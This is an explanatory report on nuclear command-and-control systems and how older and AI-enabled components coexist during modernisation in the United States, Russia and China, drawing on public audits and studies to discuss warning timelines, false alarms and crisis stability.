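# Old and AI-enabled nuclear command systems in use together: effects on signalling and stability

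## How nuclear warning and command systems work

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the collection of sensors, computers, links, command posts and procedures that a nuclear-armed state uses to detect an attack and to order, or withhold, a nuclear strike. The American system has perhaps 250 separate parts on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Its designers face two demands that are in tension: an order from the president must always get through, and no weapon may ever go off without one.

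Nuclear-armed states are replacing warning sensors, computers and communications that date from the Cold War, and adding artificial intelligence to some of them. The work will take decades, and in the meantime legacy systems (older ones still in service, mostly from before modern networking and machine learning) have to run alongside AI-enabled ones, which use machine learning to detect, classify, predict, summarise or recommend something. Analysts disagree about whether this overlap makes nuclear war more likely.

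This section describes the American system because the fullest public accounts are of that system. Russia, China and the other nuclear powers organise their systems differently, and every government keeps the details secret. Researchers and former officials reconstructed the published timelines, and the minutes given are approximate.

### From launch to order

If what looks like a Russian intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) launches from its silo, US infrared satellites detect the heat from its motors within about one minute. The motors burn for four to seven minutes. These timings come from *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), a minute-by-minute reconstruction by a former US missile launch officer. Computers compare the heat signature with those from earlier launches, and the results appear on displays at several command posts at once: the North American Aerospace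 Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian warning organisation in Colorado; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and its alternate site.

By about the fourth minute, warning crews at NORAD and Strategic Command must report how confident they are that a missile threatens North America. Blair lists the possible levels as none, medium or high.

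Officials then discuss the warning in conference calls. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), described three levels of call. Duty officers hold a "missile display conference" to examine ambiguous data. If the NORAD commander sees a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brings in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts precautions to help the forces survive. A "missile attack conference" adds the president, and none had ever been held when the report was published. More recent accounts use other names. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists study that draws on interviews with former officials, describes an emergency conference that adds progressively more senior people, and a separate "nuclear decision conference"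 that starts once the president wants to discuss strike options. In a massive surprise attack, the duty officers would probably skip the intermediate steps and call the president at once.

In Blair's timeline, the president hears of the threat between the fourth and ninth minutes, and the head of Strategic Command then takes about a minute to explain it and the possible responses. Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight between the tenth and fifteenth minutes. The president deliberates until about the seventeenth minute.

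Only the US president can order a nuclear strike, and nobody else has to agree. Advisers may join the call if they can reach a line in time. The president can pick from a book of prepared strike options, ask for a new one if time allows, or wait to see whether anything lands. To order a strike, the president reads out a code to prove their identity, and the Pentagon centre turns the choice into an Emergency Action Message of about 150 characters, which contains the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews check the message against codes in their safes. Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 ICBMs, and the "votes" of two crews are enough to fire them.

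ICBMs can leave their silos about two minutes after the order arrives. Submarines take about 15 minutes to launch according to Knight-Boyle, or 12 according to Lewis in *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate*. Nobody can recall a missile after launch. In Blair's timeline, the American ICBMs fire between the 22nd and 27th minutes, and the first Russian warheads explode between the 27th and 30th.

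All this assumes an ICBM, which takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. The Congressional Research Service notes in a separate briefing on launch authority that a missile from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in half that time. On Blair's schedule, it would land about two minutes before the president finished deciding. The chain would have to run much faster, or the United States would have to respond with whatever survived.

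### Two kinds of sensor, two kinds of error

The warning sequence deliberately uses both satellites and radars. Under the rule of dual phenomenology, two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects should confirm an attack before anyone treats it as real. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning missile motor, while radars detect radio waves reflected off a solid object. Hart and Goldwater pointed out that sources in the atmosphere and on the ground can give off infrared signals like those of a missile, but a heat source that causes a false satellite detection will not usually produce a radar track as well.

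The rule's first limit is timing. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Yet in Blair's timeline the president is on the call before the ground radars have detected anything, and Knight-Boyle warns that a president could order a launch before they do. These accounts may use "alert" in different senses. Either way, it is safer to treat dual phenomenology as a rule for confirming an attack than as a guarantee that a president will hear only of confirmed attacks.

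It also does not protect against errors that arise after the sensors have collected their data. If a computer or communications link corrupts the data, two working sensors can feed one false display. By 1980, the American designers had a partial answer. The satellites and one type of radar sent data directly to all four main command posts as well as through NORAD, so officers could compare two versions. Even when both sensors agree and the data arrive intact, they show only that a missile is coming, not whether its warhead is nuclear or conventional.

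Every warning system has to trade off false negatives, which are real attacks that it misses, against false positives, which are alarms when there is no attack. A more sensitive detector catches more real launches but also reacts to more fires, reflections and stray rocket bodies. A less sensitive one does the reverse. Requiring two sensors to agree also reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks. As an invented example, suppose that each sensor misses one attack in 100 and gives a false alarm on one in 100 days without an attack, and that their errors are independent. If officers require both sensors to agree, false alarms fall to one day in 10,000, but missed attacks rise to about two in 100. If they accept an alarm from either sensor, missed attacks fall to one in 10,000, but false alarms rise to about two days in 100. If the errors are not independent, for example because the sensors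 share a computer, combining them helps less, or not at all.

Real attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm from a sensitive system will be false, and people have to assess them. Hart and Goldwater reported that in the eighteen months to the end of June 1980, the United States held 3,703 routine missile display conferences, some only because technicians had moved or adjusted a sensor. Another 147 dealt with detections that might have threatened North America. Four incidents went on to a threat assessment conference, and none was an attack.

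### Decision time and stability

Estimates of how long a president would have to think are all very short. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates of less than ten minutes, Blair's schedule allows about seven after the first briefing, and NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit) says two or three at most. The estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about how long the steps before and after the decision take, and nobody outside government can check those assumptions.

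The time is that short only if the president wants to fire before the attack lands. This option, called launch on warning, means launching a retaliatory strike after an attack is detected but before it arrives. American officials tend to use "launch under attack" for much the same option. The argument for having it starts with the ICBMs, which sit in fixed silos whose locations an attacker knows and may not survive if they are not launched before the attack arrives.

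The alternative is to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate, which requires what is called a second-strike capability. For the United States, submarines at sea provide most of this capability, and bombers that have already left their bases add to it. But a surviving submarine is of little use if no order can reach it. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required of the Pentagon, lists the fear of losing contact with the forces as a separate source of time pressure. Second-strike capability therefore depends on the command network as much as on the weapons, and any change to that network affects it.

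Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by striking first during a crisis. This holds when both sides can retaliate even after being attacked, so each can safely wait. But if one side doubts that its missiles or command posts would survive an attack, waiting looks dangerous, and a rival that knows this has reason to fear a first strike.

The argument over launch on warning is old. Critics say that a hurried president could start a war over a false alarm. Defenders reply that the option discourages attack, that the president is always free to wait, and that an ambiguous warning outside a crisis would hardly persuade anyone that Russia had launched an all-out attack. Chambers and colleagues side with the defenders and recommend keeping the option, but they also want forces and communications sturdy enough that a president would rarely feel pushed to use it. Most critics could agree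 with that second recommendation. The two sides still disagree about how a frightened person with a few minutes to decide would behave if prompt launch were an option, and there is no direct evidence on that.

### What AI could do, and what older software does already

Computers have been in the warning chain for decades. Saltini and colleagues describe software that generates an alert when a heat signature or trajectory crosses a preset threshold, and other software that works out where a missile will land. These programs follow rules written by engineers, and the same input always gives the same output. A machine-learning program instead derives its own patterns from example data, which lets it handle messier inputs but makes its mistakes harder to foresee. Mishra and Reiner (2025) use "AI" for both kinds of program in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*,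 and in that broad sense AI has long been part of nuclear systems. Below, "AI-enabled" refers only to machine learning, because that is the new part.

Six kinds of task come up repeatedly in these two primers:

| Task | What older automation does | What machine learning could add |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Raises an alert when a reading crosses a preset threshold | Separates normal activity from threats by learned patterns |
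| Sensor fusion | Matches satellite detections with radar tracks | Combines many more sources, of more kinds, at greater speed |
| Forecasting | Calculates trajectory, impact point and time to impact | Estimates the chance of an attack before launch, from troop movements or supply lines |
| Summarising | Shows standard displays and force-status reports | Condenses intelligence reports and diplomatic messages |
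| Planning | Draws on prepared options and fixed flight profiles | Generates and re-ranks strike options as intelligence changes |
| Maintenance | Reports the current readiness of forces | Predicts equipment failures from past data |

Some of this already exists. Mishra and Reiner cite Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. The data previously sat in separate systems. Much of the rest is inference. Saltini and colleagues say they pieced together likely uses from public statements because so much of the subject is secret. Those statements do indicate support for using AI. General Anthony Cotton, the head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that AI was central to modernising NC3.

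The tasks also carry very different risks. A maintenance program that wrongly predicts a pump failure leads to an unnecessary inspection, while a detection program that wrongly reports a launch starts the clock described above. Machine learning is attractive for early warning mainly because a better detector can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, instead of trading one for the other. However, someone still has to choose the threshold, and developers have only tests and simulations to train on, with no recordings of a real nuclear missile attack.

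None of the six tasks includes the authority to launch. Since 2022, US policy has been to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve an action before it happens, for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because a decision-support tool, which advises without deciding, can determine most of what the president knows at minute nine without changing the president's authority.

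### Two kinds of mixture

Old and new systems can coexist in two ways, and arguments about the transition period often slide from one to the other.

One kind of mixture occurs within a single state. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) calls the American network a "patchwork", a term taken from earlier writers. Separate military services built the network piece by piece over decades, and they are now replacing it the same way, with each satellite, aircraft and radio link on its own schedule. A new satellite may therefore send data to an old computer, or an officer may have to compare the output of a learned model with that of an older threshold alarm. Errors can enter the data where two generations of equipment connect, and people can misjudge which source to trust.

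The other kind of mixture is between rivals, when one nuclear power has modernised further than another or uses AI differently. Saltini and colleagues contrast the United States and Russia, which must refit large Cold War networks without ever switching them off, with China, whose simpler network has less old hardware to work around. The trouble would come from what each government believes about how fast its rival can react, how its rival's machines will classify a troop movement or a test launch, and whether its own forces would still survive a first strike.

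A state that finishes its modernisation programme quickly no longer has old and new systems mixed in its own network, but it may widen the gap with a slower rival. Slowing down to stay level with the rival keeps the old systems in service for longer.

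## Which systems are old and which are new in the United States, Russia and China

The United States is replacing all of its land-based missiles and much of its nuclear command network, slowly and largely in public. Russia lost much of its Soviet warning network after 1991 and has since rebuilt it. China never had a full warning network and is building one now. Outsiders know most about the American programme, because auditors report on it to Congress. Information about Russia comes from official statements and from researchers who track satellites and study photographs of radar sites. Much of the public detail about China comes from the US Defense Department, which is not a neutral source.

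A system's age does not determine whether it uses AI. A new missile or satellite may contain no machine learning, and one of the most concrete American AI proposals of 2026 concerns a missile from 1970.

### Minuteman III and its replacement

The Minuteman III is the only American ICBM in service. The Air Force first deployed it in 1970, expecting to keep it for ten years, then repeatedly extended its life. Besides the missiles, the weapon system includes 450 silos, 45 underground launch control centres and a network of hardened cables connecting them. Only 400 of the silos hold missiles, because the United States emptied the other 50 to comply with New START, an arms treaty with Russia that expired in February 2026.

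These figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025) is the public version of a classified report on how the Air Force plans to move from Minuteman III to a new missile called Sentinel. In a 2016 audit, GAO found that a computer system that helped to coordinate American nuclear forces still used eight-inch floppy disks. The Air Force replaced the disks in 2019.

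Sentinel is supposed to replace the missiles, silos, launch equipment and command system. In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the programme's cost had grown by 37 percent, enough to trigger a law that requires the Pentagon to recertify a programme or cancel it. The Pentagon recertified Sentinel that July but withdrew "Milestone B", the approval that lets a programme enter full development. It blamed an unrealistic schedule, an incomplete basic design and an industry that had lost much of its capacity to build ICBMs. The cost estimate is now $141 billion or more.

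The delay means the old missile has to last longer. In 2021 the Air Force told Congress that Minuteman III would reach the end of its life in 2036. It is now studying whether to keep the missile running until 2050, and the office in charge of it has concluded that this is feasible. Officials told GAO that the missile is performing well and that they have enough missiles to meet alert requirements until 2050. They were less sure about the electrical equipment on the ground, including the equipment that keeps a missile ready and connected to its crew. Parts as basic as resistors and capacitors could degrade to unacceptable levels. The Pentagon classified the details, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the problem is.

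The Air Force may also run short of parts for flight tests. It fires several unarmed Minuteman missiles a year to check that they still work, and each test uses up parts that are hard to replace. In 2020 the defence secretary allowed it to conduct fewer tests to save parts. Officials now say that testing has to continue until 2045, but GAO found no plan for any tests after 2030. If the parts run short, the Air Force will have less evidence about the missile's reliability when its age makes that evidence more important.

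### Two missile systems at once

The Air Force has to take Minuteman silos out of service in stages as it builds the new force, while keeping enough missiles on alert to meet targets set by Strategic Command. It plans to begin with empty silos, so it has concentrated most of the 50 empty silos at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, the first base due to convert, by putting missiles back into silos at the other two bases.

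Launch officers and maintenance crews will work on either Minuteman or Sentinel, but security forces will guard both. In January 2025, Air Force planners estimated that they would need 19 percent more launch officers, 10 percent more maintainers and 5 percent more security staff in the peak years. They expected those peaks between 2028 and 2030, which now looks too early. Because a maintainer takes about six years to train, the Air Force must commit to much of this staffing long before it can be confident of the schedule.

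GAO mainly criticised the Air Force for having no risk management plan for the transition. Officials replied that they were already managing risk, and GAO did find that nine working groups and meetings had discussed it. But the Air Force had no single document setting out how to identify and respond to risks, no register showing who was responsible for each one, and no regular report for senior leaders. GAO made six recommendations, including a plan that covers the ageing of Minuteman. The Air Force accepted all six but did not describe what it would do about them.

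The public report shows that in 2025 the organisation responsible for running both systems had no single place where anyone would be sure to notice if the two interfered with each other. This is a finding about project management. The report does not show that the systems will interfere, and it gives no estimate of the chance of a false alarm or an unauthorised launch.

GAO also asked the Air Force to study putting more warheads on fewer missiles while silos are out of service. Each Minuteman III carries one warhead but can carry up to three. In a 2020 strategy, the Air Force called this option desirable but noted that it would need a change in US policy. Russia or China could see this temporary measure as a build-up.

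### What has changed since the audit

Air Force Global Strike Command took the first silo of the old Minuteman system offline in autumn 2025, according to *Delivering deterrence*, the U.S. Air Force's February 2026 announcement of the restructured programme. Tolman (2026) reported in *New Sentinel missile system will bring major changes to F.E. Warren* that parts of the system were being dismantled by September 2026.

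The February announcement also set new Air Force targets: Milestone B by the end of 2026, a first launch in 2027 and an initial capability in the early 2030s. GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026), published the same month, gives March 2028 for the first flight. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) explains that the 2027 test will use a launch pad, while the 2028 test will be the first full flight from a silo. The programme appeared to be holding to the 2027 date in September, when engineers finished stacking an inert missile. Stassis (2026), in *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*, reported that flight tests were still due in 2027.

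The Air Force had hoped to reuse the old silos, but many turned out to be too worn or too expensive to refit, so it now intends to dig 450 new ones. According to Hadley (2026), in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*, up to 120 of these could be on land the Air Force does not yet own, and in October it began a new environmental review to cover the change. New silos may make the overlap easier to manage, because a crew can in principle keep an old missile on alert while builders work at another site. But they also add land purchases and 450 excavations to a programme that is already late.

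The links between crews and missiles will also be new. The Air Force expects to build thousands of miles of secure underground infrastructure and three new command centres, one at each missile base. The first is under construction at F.E. Warren. Army Recognition's *U.S. Plans $2 Billion Underground Network for New LGM-35A Sentinel ICBM* (2026) puts the planned cost of the hardened network at $2 billion.

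Sentinel's software may prove harder to complete than its construction. In its February snapshot, GAO described Sentinel as software-intensive and reported that the Air Force and its contractor, Northrop Grumman, had yet to settle the software's design. Neither that document nor the Air Force announcement mentions machine learning in Sentinel. On the public evidence, the largest changeover in the American nuclear force replaces old hardware with modern digital equipment, possibly without AI.

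GAO repeated its criticism of the missing risk plan in February 2026, but it was summarising its earlier audit and had not checked again. The Air Force announcement describes new task forces at the bases and a single general with authority over the whole programme, which might help, but it does not mention a risk plan. In July, GAO's yearly review of weapons programmes found that Sentinel still faced significant cost, schedule and design problems, according to Defense Daily's *GAO: Nuclear Modernization Programs Show Mixed Progress*. The Milestone B decision was still pending on 5 December, when an official described it as near, according to *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026).

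### American satellites, radars and communications

US warning satellites come from several generations. The United States launched 23 satellites under the Defense Support Program, which began in the 1970s. About three are still in orbit and perhaps one still works, according to The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site. Under the successor program, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the United States has launched six satellites since 2011 and placed sensors on four others. The next system, Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR), will have only four satellites. Breaking Defense reported in June 2025 that the first would launch no earlier than March 2026. Its sensors should be more sensitive than those of SBIRS, but the overall design is similar.

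The Pentagon's larger change is to add many small satellites in low orbits, which an enemy would find harder to destroy all at once. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) reports that the agency building them plans to award contracts for a new batch every two years and to replace each batch about five years after launch. If launches also come every two years, two or three batches will be working at any time, so this part of the network will always contain a mixture of older and newer satellites. GAO also warned that the agency had been unrealistic about the risks to delivery.

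On the ground, the Space Force operates large warning radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland, the United Kingdom and elsewhere, and upgrades them from time to time. A processing system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment combines data from the radars and the satellites to assess whether an attack is under way. The Space Force upgrades this in stages too, so the same system has to accept data from several generations of sensor. According to Cortino and Murphy, the last significant upgrade of the American network as a whole was in the 1980s.

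Parts of a single communications system can be deployed years apart. The United States launched the first of its current hardened communications satellites, called AEHF, in 2010. In February 2024 the head of Strategic Command told Congress that all the satellites were in place but that the terminals for using them at command posts were only "nearing" full deployment. By then, more than thirteen years after the first launch, the Space Force was already developing the next generation of satellites. Cortino and Murphy also caution that the newer links, which increasingly resemble the internet, may not all have been tested under the conditions of a nuclear war.

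The airborne command posts are older. The E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could direct a war if command centres on the ground were destroyed, dates from the 1970s. In 2024 the Pentagon chose a company to build its replacement. The E-6B relays orders to submarines and can also send launch commands to land-based missiles. The Navy is extending its life to the 2038 fiscal year, but its successor, the E-130J, will take over only the submarine role. In December 2025 the Air Force announced a meeting with companies about replacing the E-6B in its missile role, according to the Congressional Research Service. The E-6B's two roles will therefore pass to separate programmes on different schedules, and the one for the missile role has barely begun.

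The Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion between 2025 and 2034 on maintaining the old parts of the command network and buying new ones.

### AI in the American network

Public sources confirm less AI in US warning systems than the public debate might suggest. NORAD's Pathfinder, which merges data from hundreds of sensors, is one of the few named examples. The missile-warning system itself relies on what *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) calls semi-automated technology to detect and track launches, a term broad enough to cover decades of conventional software. The Congressional Research Service's description of the system that combines satellite and radar data does not mention machine learning, but a short public primer would probably leave it out even if the system used it.

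The clearest new proposal is for an AI agent to help maintain Minuteman III, for which the Air Force asked companies for ideas on 24 July 2026. Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026) reports that records about the missile are scattered over about 60 unconnected systems, from shared networks to the hard drives of individual computers. Staff spend many hours combining them by hand to work out, for example, when a part will need replacing. The agent would bring design drawings, maintenance data and other records together in one place, in close to real time. Earlier attempts to centralise the data failed.

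The notice gives the agent no role in launching missiles. The first phase would cover only sensitive unclassified data, and secret material could be added later. The notice was a request for information, an early stage of procurement that may not lead to a purchase. Separately, the Pentagon awarded $31 million to Air, a company formerly called Govini, for work that includes mapping weak points in the missile's supply chain.

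An agent like this would have a much smaller role than an AI that advises a president. If it misread a drawing, the likely result would be a late or unnecessary repair. But it would add AI directly to a legacy system, and its output could affect which missiles and control centres the Air Force believes are in good order. It would also have to learn from records that the Air Force has struggled to put together.

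American policy allows much more use of AI. Strategic Command says it will use AI to speed up human decisions while keeping a human in the loop. Congress has declared that AI should not weaken the rule that carrying out a president's order requires positive human action. Neither statement specifies which tools officers already use to sort warning data or prepare briefings for a president, and this is the biggest gap in the inventory of American systems.

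### Russia: a network lost and rebuilt

When the Soviet Union broke up, several of its warning radars ended up in foreign countries. Russia stopped using one in Latvia in 1998, two in Ukraine in 2009 and one in Azerbaijan in 2012. It replaced the lost coverage with a new family of radars called Voronezh, which are built from factory-made modules and take much less time to put up than the giant Soviet radars did. At the end of 2017, the Russian military announced that its radars covered every approach to the country. Some Soviet designs remain in use, including the large Don-2N radar outside Moscow.

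Russia's replacement of its early-warning satellites went less smoothly, because the old system failed before the new one was ready. The Soviet-era satellites failed one after another, and by early 2015 none was working, according to Pavel Podvig, an independent researcher on Russian nuclear forces. The first replacement, of a type called Tundra, did not launch until November 2015, so Russia had to rely on radars alone for most of that year. A radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, so Russian officers would have had less warning of an American ICBM attack and no second kind of sensor to check the radar data against. The gap led to no publicly known disaster.

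Russia launched six Tundra satellites between 2015 and the end of 2022. It does not publish how many are working, so outsiders have to infer the number from small changes in their orbits. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones hit one of Russia's new radars, the Voronezh station at Armavir in southern Russia, and satellite photographs showed damage. Russia's nuclear policy, as revised in November 2024, lists reliable information about a ballistic missile attack as grounds for a nuclear response, so its option to launch on warning depends on these satellites and radars.

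Vladimir Putin said in February 2024 that modern weapons made up 95 percent of Russia's strategic nuclear forces. This official figure covers only weapons, so it reveals little about the computers and cables that control them. Russia also still has old missiles, such as the heavy R-36M2, which entered service in 1988. Its replacement, Sarmat, has had serious test failures, including one in September 2024 that wrecked its silo.

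Much less is public about command and communications. The briefcase that connects the Russian president to the military, known as Cheget, belongs to a system introduced in the 1980s. In November 2020 Putin said that a new protected command post for the nuclear forces was almost finished, and that control equipment was constantly being updated but remained as simple and reliable as a Kalashnikov rifle. A president would say this whether or not it was true, but if it is accurate, Russian designers may be wary of complicated software in this part of the system.

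Russia has not publicly confirmed any use of machine learning in missile warning or launch decisions. The two systems usually cited as "Russian nuclear AI", Perimeter and Poseidon, are not evidence of it. Perimeter, a Cold War system for sending launch orders if the leadership is killed, uses a much older kind of automation. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, presumably needs some ability to navigate on its own, but that has no bearing on how Russia would detect an attack. AI in Russian warning systems is possible, and the government has reasons to want it, but so far its use is only alleged.

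### China: a new network and a possible new posture

China built one large warning radar in the 1970s, on a mountainside north-west of Beijing, and later abandoned it. For decades after that, its nuclear forces barely needed early warning, because China had few missiles, stored most of its warheads apart from them, and planned to retaliate after an attack had landed. Crews of its oldest silo-based missile, the DF-5, traditionally had to load its liquid fuel before launch, so firing it within minutes of a warning was hardly practical.

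Most of China's nuclear system has changed within about ten years. China has built several large radars that resemble American ones and has put infrared warning satellites into high orbits. Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China create a missile-warning system, although neither government has explained what the help involved. In 2021, American researchers studying satellite photographs found three new fields in northern and western China with about 320 missile silos in all.

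The US Defense Department's December 2025 report on the Chinese military gives the most specific public account of how these parts might work together. It says China's Huoyan-1 satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert reaches a command centre within three or four minutes. Ground radars could then confirm the attack, probably in time for Chinese leaders to fire back before the missiles landed. If those figures are right, China's warning chain is about as fast as the American one in Blair's reconstruction, in which crews at NORAD and Strategic Command report by the fourth minute.

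The same report says that China has probably loaded the new silos with more than 100 solid-fuel missiles, which can launch much faster than the old liquid-fuelled ones. It also describes a December 2024 exercise in which Chinese forces fired several ICBMs in quick succession. The Pentagon concludes that China is moving towards an "early warning counterstrike" posture, meaning launch on warning.

The evidence about China's equipment is fairly good, since silos and radars are visible from space, but the evidence about its posture is weaker. A country would need solid-fuel missiles, warning satellites and practice launches to launch on warning, but China could also want them to give its leaders that option, without any settled plan to use it. Beijing maintains that it will never use nuclear weapons first, but this does not rule out launch on warning, which a government could regard as retaliation.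 Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows what orders the crews have, how many missiles have warheads attached on an ordinary day, or how much officers trust a warning system with so little operating history.

China's use of AI is just as uncertain. Its military writes a lot about "intelligentised" warfare, and Chinese engineers have published research on using machine learning to recognise targets in radar and infrared data, but neither proves that such software runs in the warning network. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Like the American policy, that agreement would still allow AI in the sensors and the briefings. China may find it easier than its rivals do to add AI, since it has less old hardware to connect to, as Saltini and colleagues pointed out.

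### How long the overlap will last

The table compares the three states on the public evidence. "Unknown" means that the government concerned has not published enough to tell.

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning satellites** | A few from the Defense Support Program; SBIRS in service; newer types on the way | Soviet satellites gone; six Tundra launched 2015–2022, number working unknown | Infrared satellites, mostly from the past decade |
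| **Warning radars** | Older stations, upgraded in stages | Mostly new Voronezh stations, some Soviet designs | Mostly new |
| **Processing** | One system upgraded in stages for several generations of sensor | Unknown | Largely unknown; reported alert in three or four minutes |
| **Communications and command posts** | AEHF satellites and 1970s–80s aircraft, all with replacements planned or under study | 1980s command system with updates; new command post announced in 2020 | Largely unknown |
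| **Land-based missiles** | Minuteman III from 1970; Sentinel due in the early 2030s | Mostly modern by Russia's count; R-36M2 from 1988 awaiting Sarmat | Old DF-5s beside about 320 newer silos |
| **Confirmed AI** | Pathfinder data merging | None in warning or launch | None in warning or launch |
| **Planned or alleged AI** | Minuteman maintenance agent sought; wider decision support intended | Alleged, with little evidence | Research published; use in service alleged |
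| **Likely overlap of old and new** | Until about 2045–2050 | Into the 2030s at least; end unknown | Into the 2030s at least; end unknown |

The American estimate is the firmest. Sentinel should begin service in the early 2030s, and Minuteman may stay until 2050. If the first new missiles are ready in 2032 and the last old ones retire in 2050, the two will operate together for 18 years. Over that period, the Air Force would have to bring an average of 25 new silos into service a year, or about one every two weeks. Finishing by 2040 would take more than one a week. The Air Force wants to keep testing Minuteman until 2045, which suggests it doesn't expect to go that fast.

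Further delay is more likely than early completion. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that the Pentagon was still struggling to deliver new technology on time and within budget, and Sentinel has a worse record than most programs. If its first deployment slips by five years and Minuteman cannot last beyond 2050, the shorter overlap would be a sign of trouble, because the Air Force would have to do the same work in less time.

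Dates for Russia and China are closer to guesses. Russia has already finished much of its changeover in sensors, but its heavy missiles and command system will probably combine old and new equipment well into the 2030s. China has fewer old parts to retire. Its longest transition may be in the habits of its officers, who were trained to wait out an attack and will have to learn to work with a network that would let them respond before the attack lands.

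The difference in age between the three countries' systems has no end date. AI software changes in months, while satellites last for years and silos for decades, and there is no reason to expect the three governments to update them at the same pace. Even if the United States retires its last Minuteman on schedule in 2050, its newest warning software will probably run alongside satellites several years older, and Russian and Chinese systems will probably differ in age from the American ones.

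## The case that mixing old and new systems is itself dangerous

Operators of an all-old command network have had decades to find and correct its faults, and engineers building an all-new one can design its parts to work together. A mixed network has neither advantage. It combines ageing parts, new parts with undiscovered faults, and connections between the two that neither set of designers tested. It also loses some of the isolation that protected the old network from intruders. The mixture will last for decades, so a serious crisis could easily occur before the transition is complete.

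Different writers make different parts of this argument, and most were not comparing a mixed network with a uniform one. Dumbacher and Stoutland (2020) make the argument most directly in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Modernization*, a study for NTI. They point out that new command systems must connect reliably to both old and new weapons. Engineers sometimes have to upgrade an old system to work with a new missile or submarine, even though the old system will be retired before the new weapon is fully in service. A 2020 commentary in C4ISRNET, a defence news site, argues that command systems with new machine-learning tools will probably be less credible, "particularly in the short term". Lin (2021), in *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, argues that components and whole architectures are most vulnerable when they are new, because users have not yet had the chance to find and fix the problems.

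None of these writers opposes modernisation. Dumbacher and Stoutland think the old systems clearly need replacing. Lin expects the finished network to be more complex than the old one. If that is right, some of the added danger would remain even after the last old part was gone.

If mixing old and new systems is itself dangerous, risk should rise while they run together and fall once the old ones are gone. If risk instead keeps rising as a network becomes more digital, the all-new network is more dangerous than the mixed one. Only some of the arguments imply that risk would fall after the overlap ends.

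### How connections multiply

The simplest argument for a hump is that the number of possible links grows faster than the number of systems. Among *n* systems, up to *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs could exchange data. Ten systems have up to 45 such links, and adding five more raises the maximum to 105.

If ten old systems get ten replacements and all twenty run at once during the changeover, the maximum number of links rises to 190. Of these, 45 join old systems to each other, and operators have tested them through long use. Another 45 join new systems to each other, and engineers designed them together. The remaining 100 join an old system to a new one and exist only during the changeover.

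The American network is much larger than this. If it has 250 parts, as the Congressional Research Service estimates, there are 31,125 possible pairs.

These figures are upper limits, because most pairs of systems never exchange anything, and good designers keep it that way. The number of links that matter may grow far more slowly than the formula's total, and for real nuclear networks that number is secret.

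Even a few links can be hard to test, though, because the two connected systems have to use the same units, the same clock and the same meaning for each value. Suppose, for example, that a new detector reports a 62 percent probability that a heat source is a missile, but an older display accepts only the three levels in Blair's timeline: none, medium or high. Someone has to write a rule that converts percentages into levels. That rule then helps determine how an attack is judged, although it belongs to neither the detector nor the display. If engineers later retrain the detector so that its percentages run higher, the rule will give wrong answers even though nobody has changed it.

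The B61-12 nuclear bomb behaves differently depending on the aircraft carrying it. According to Dumbacher and Stoutland, some aircraft connect to it through an analogue interface and can only drop it unguided, with its tail fixed in position. Others have a digital interface and can use its new guidance system. This arrangement is not known to be unsafe, but engineers have to test the bomb in both modes.

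The way governments buy equipment makes it easier to neglect the connections between systems. In the United States, the military services share the work with a defence communications agency, and Harvey, in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, says integrating their parts has been a challenge for decades. The Pentagon has since put Strategic Command in overall charge, but Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a Federation of American Scientists paper, still finds too many responsibilities divided among other organisations. Using contractors divides the work further. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, criticises a process that often outsources software and limits input from the military personnel who will use it. Each office or company can deliver a part that meets its own specification while nobody is responsible for how the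 parts work together.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea that complexity causes accidents after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. His book *Normal Accidents* classifies technologies by two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that operators do not foresee, and tight coupling means that a failure spreads before anyone has time to stop it. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its operators are. He called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, though they may be rare.

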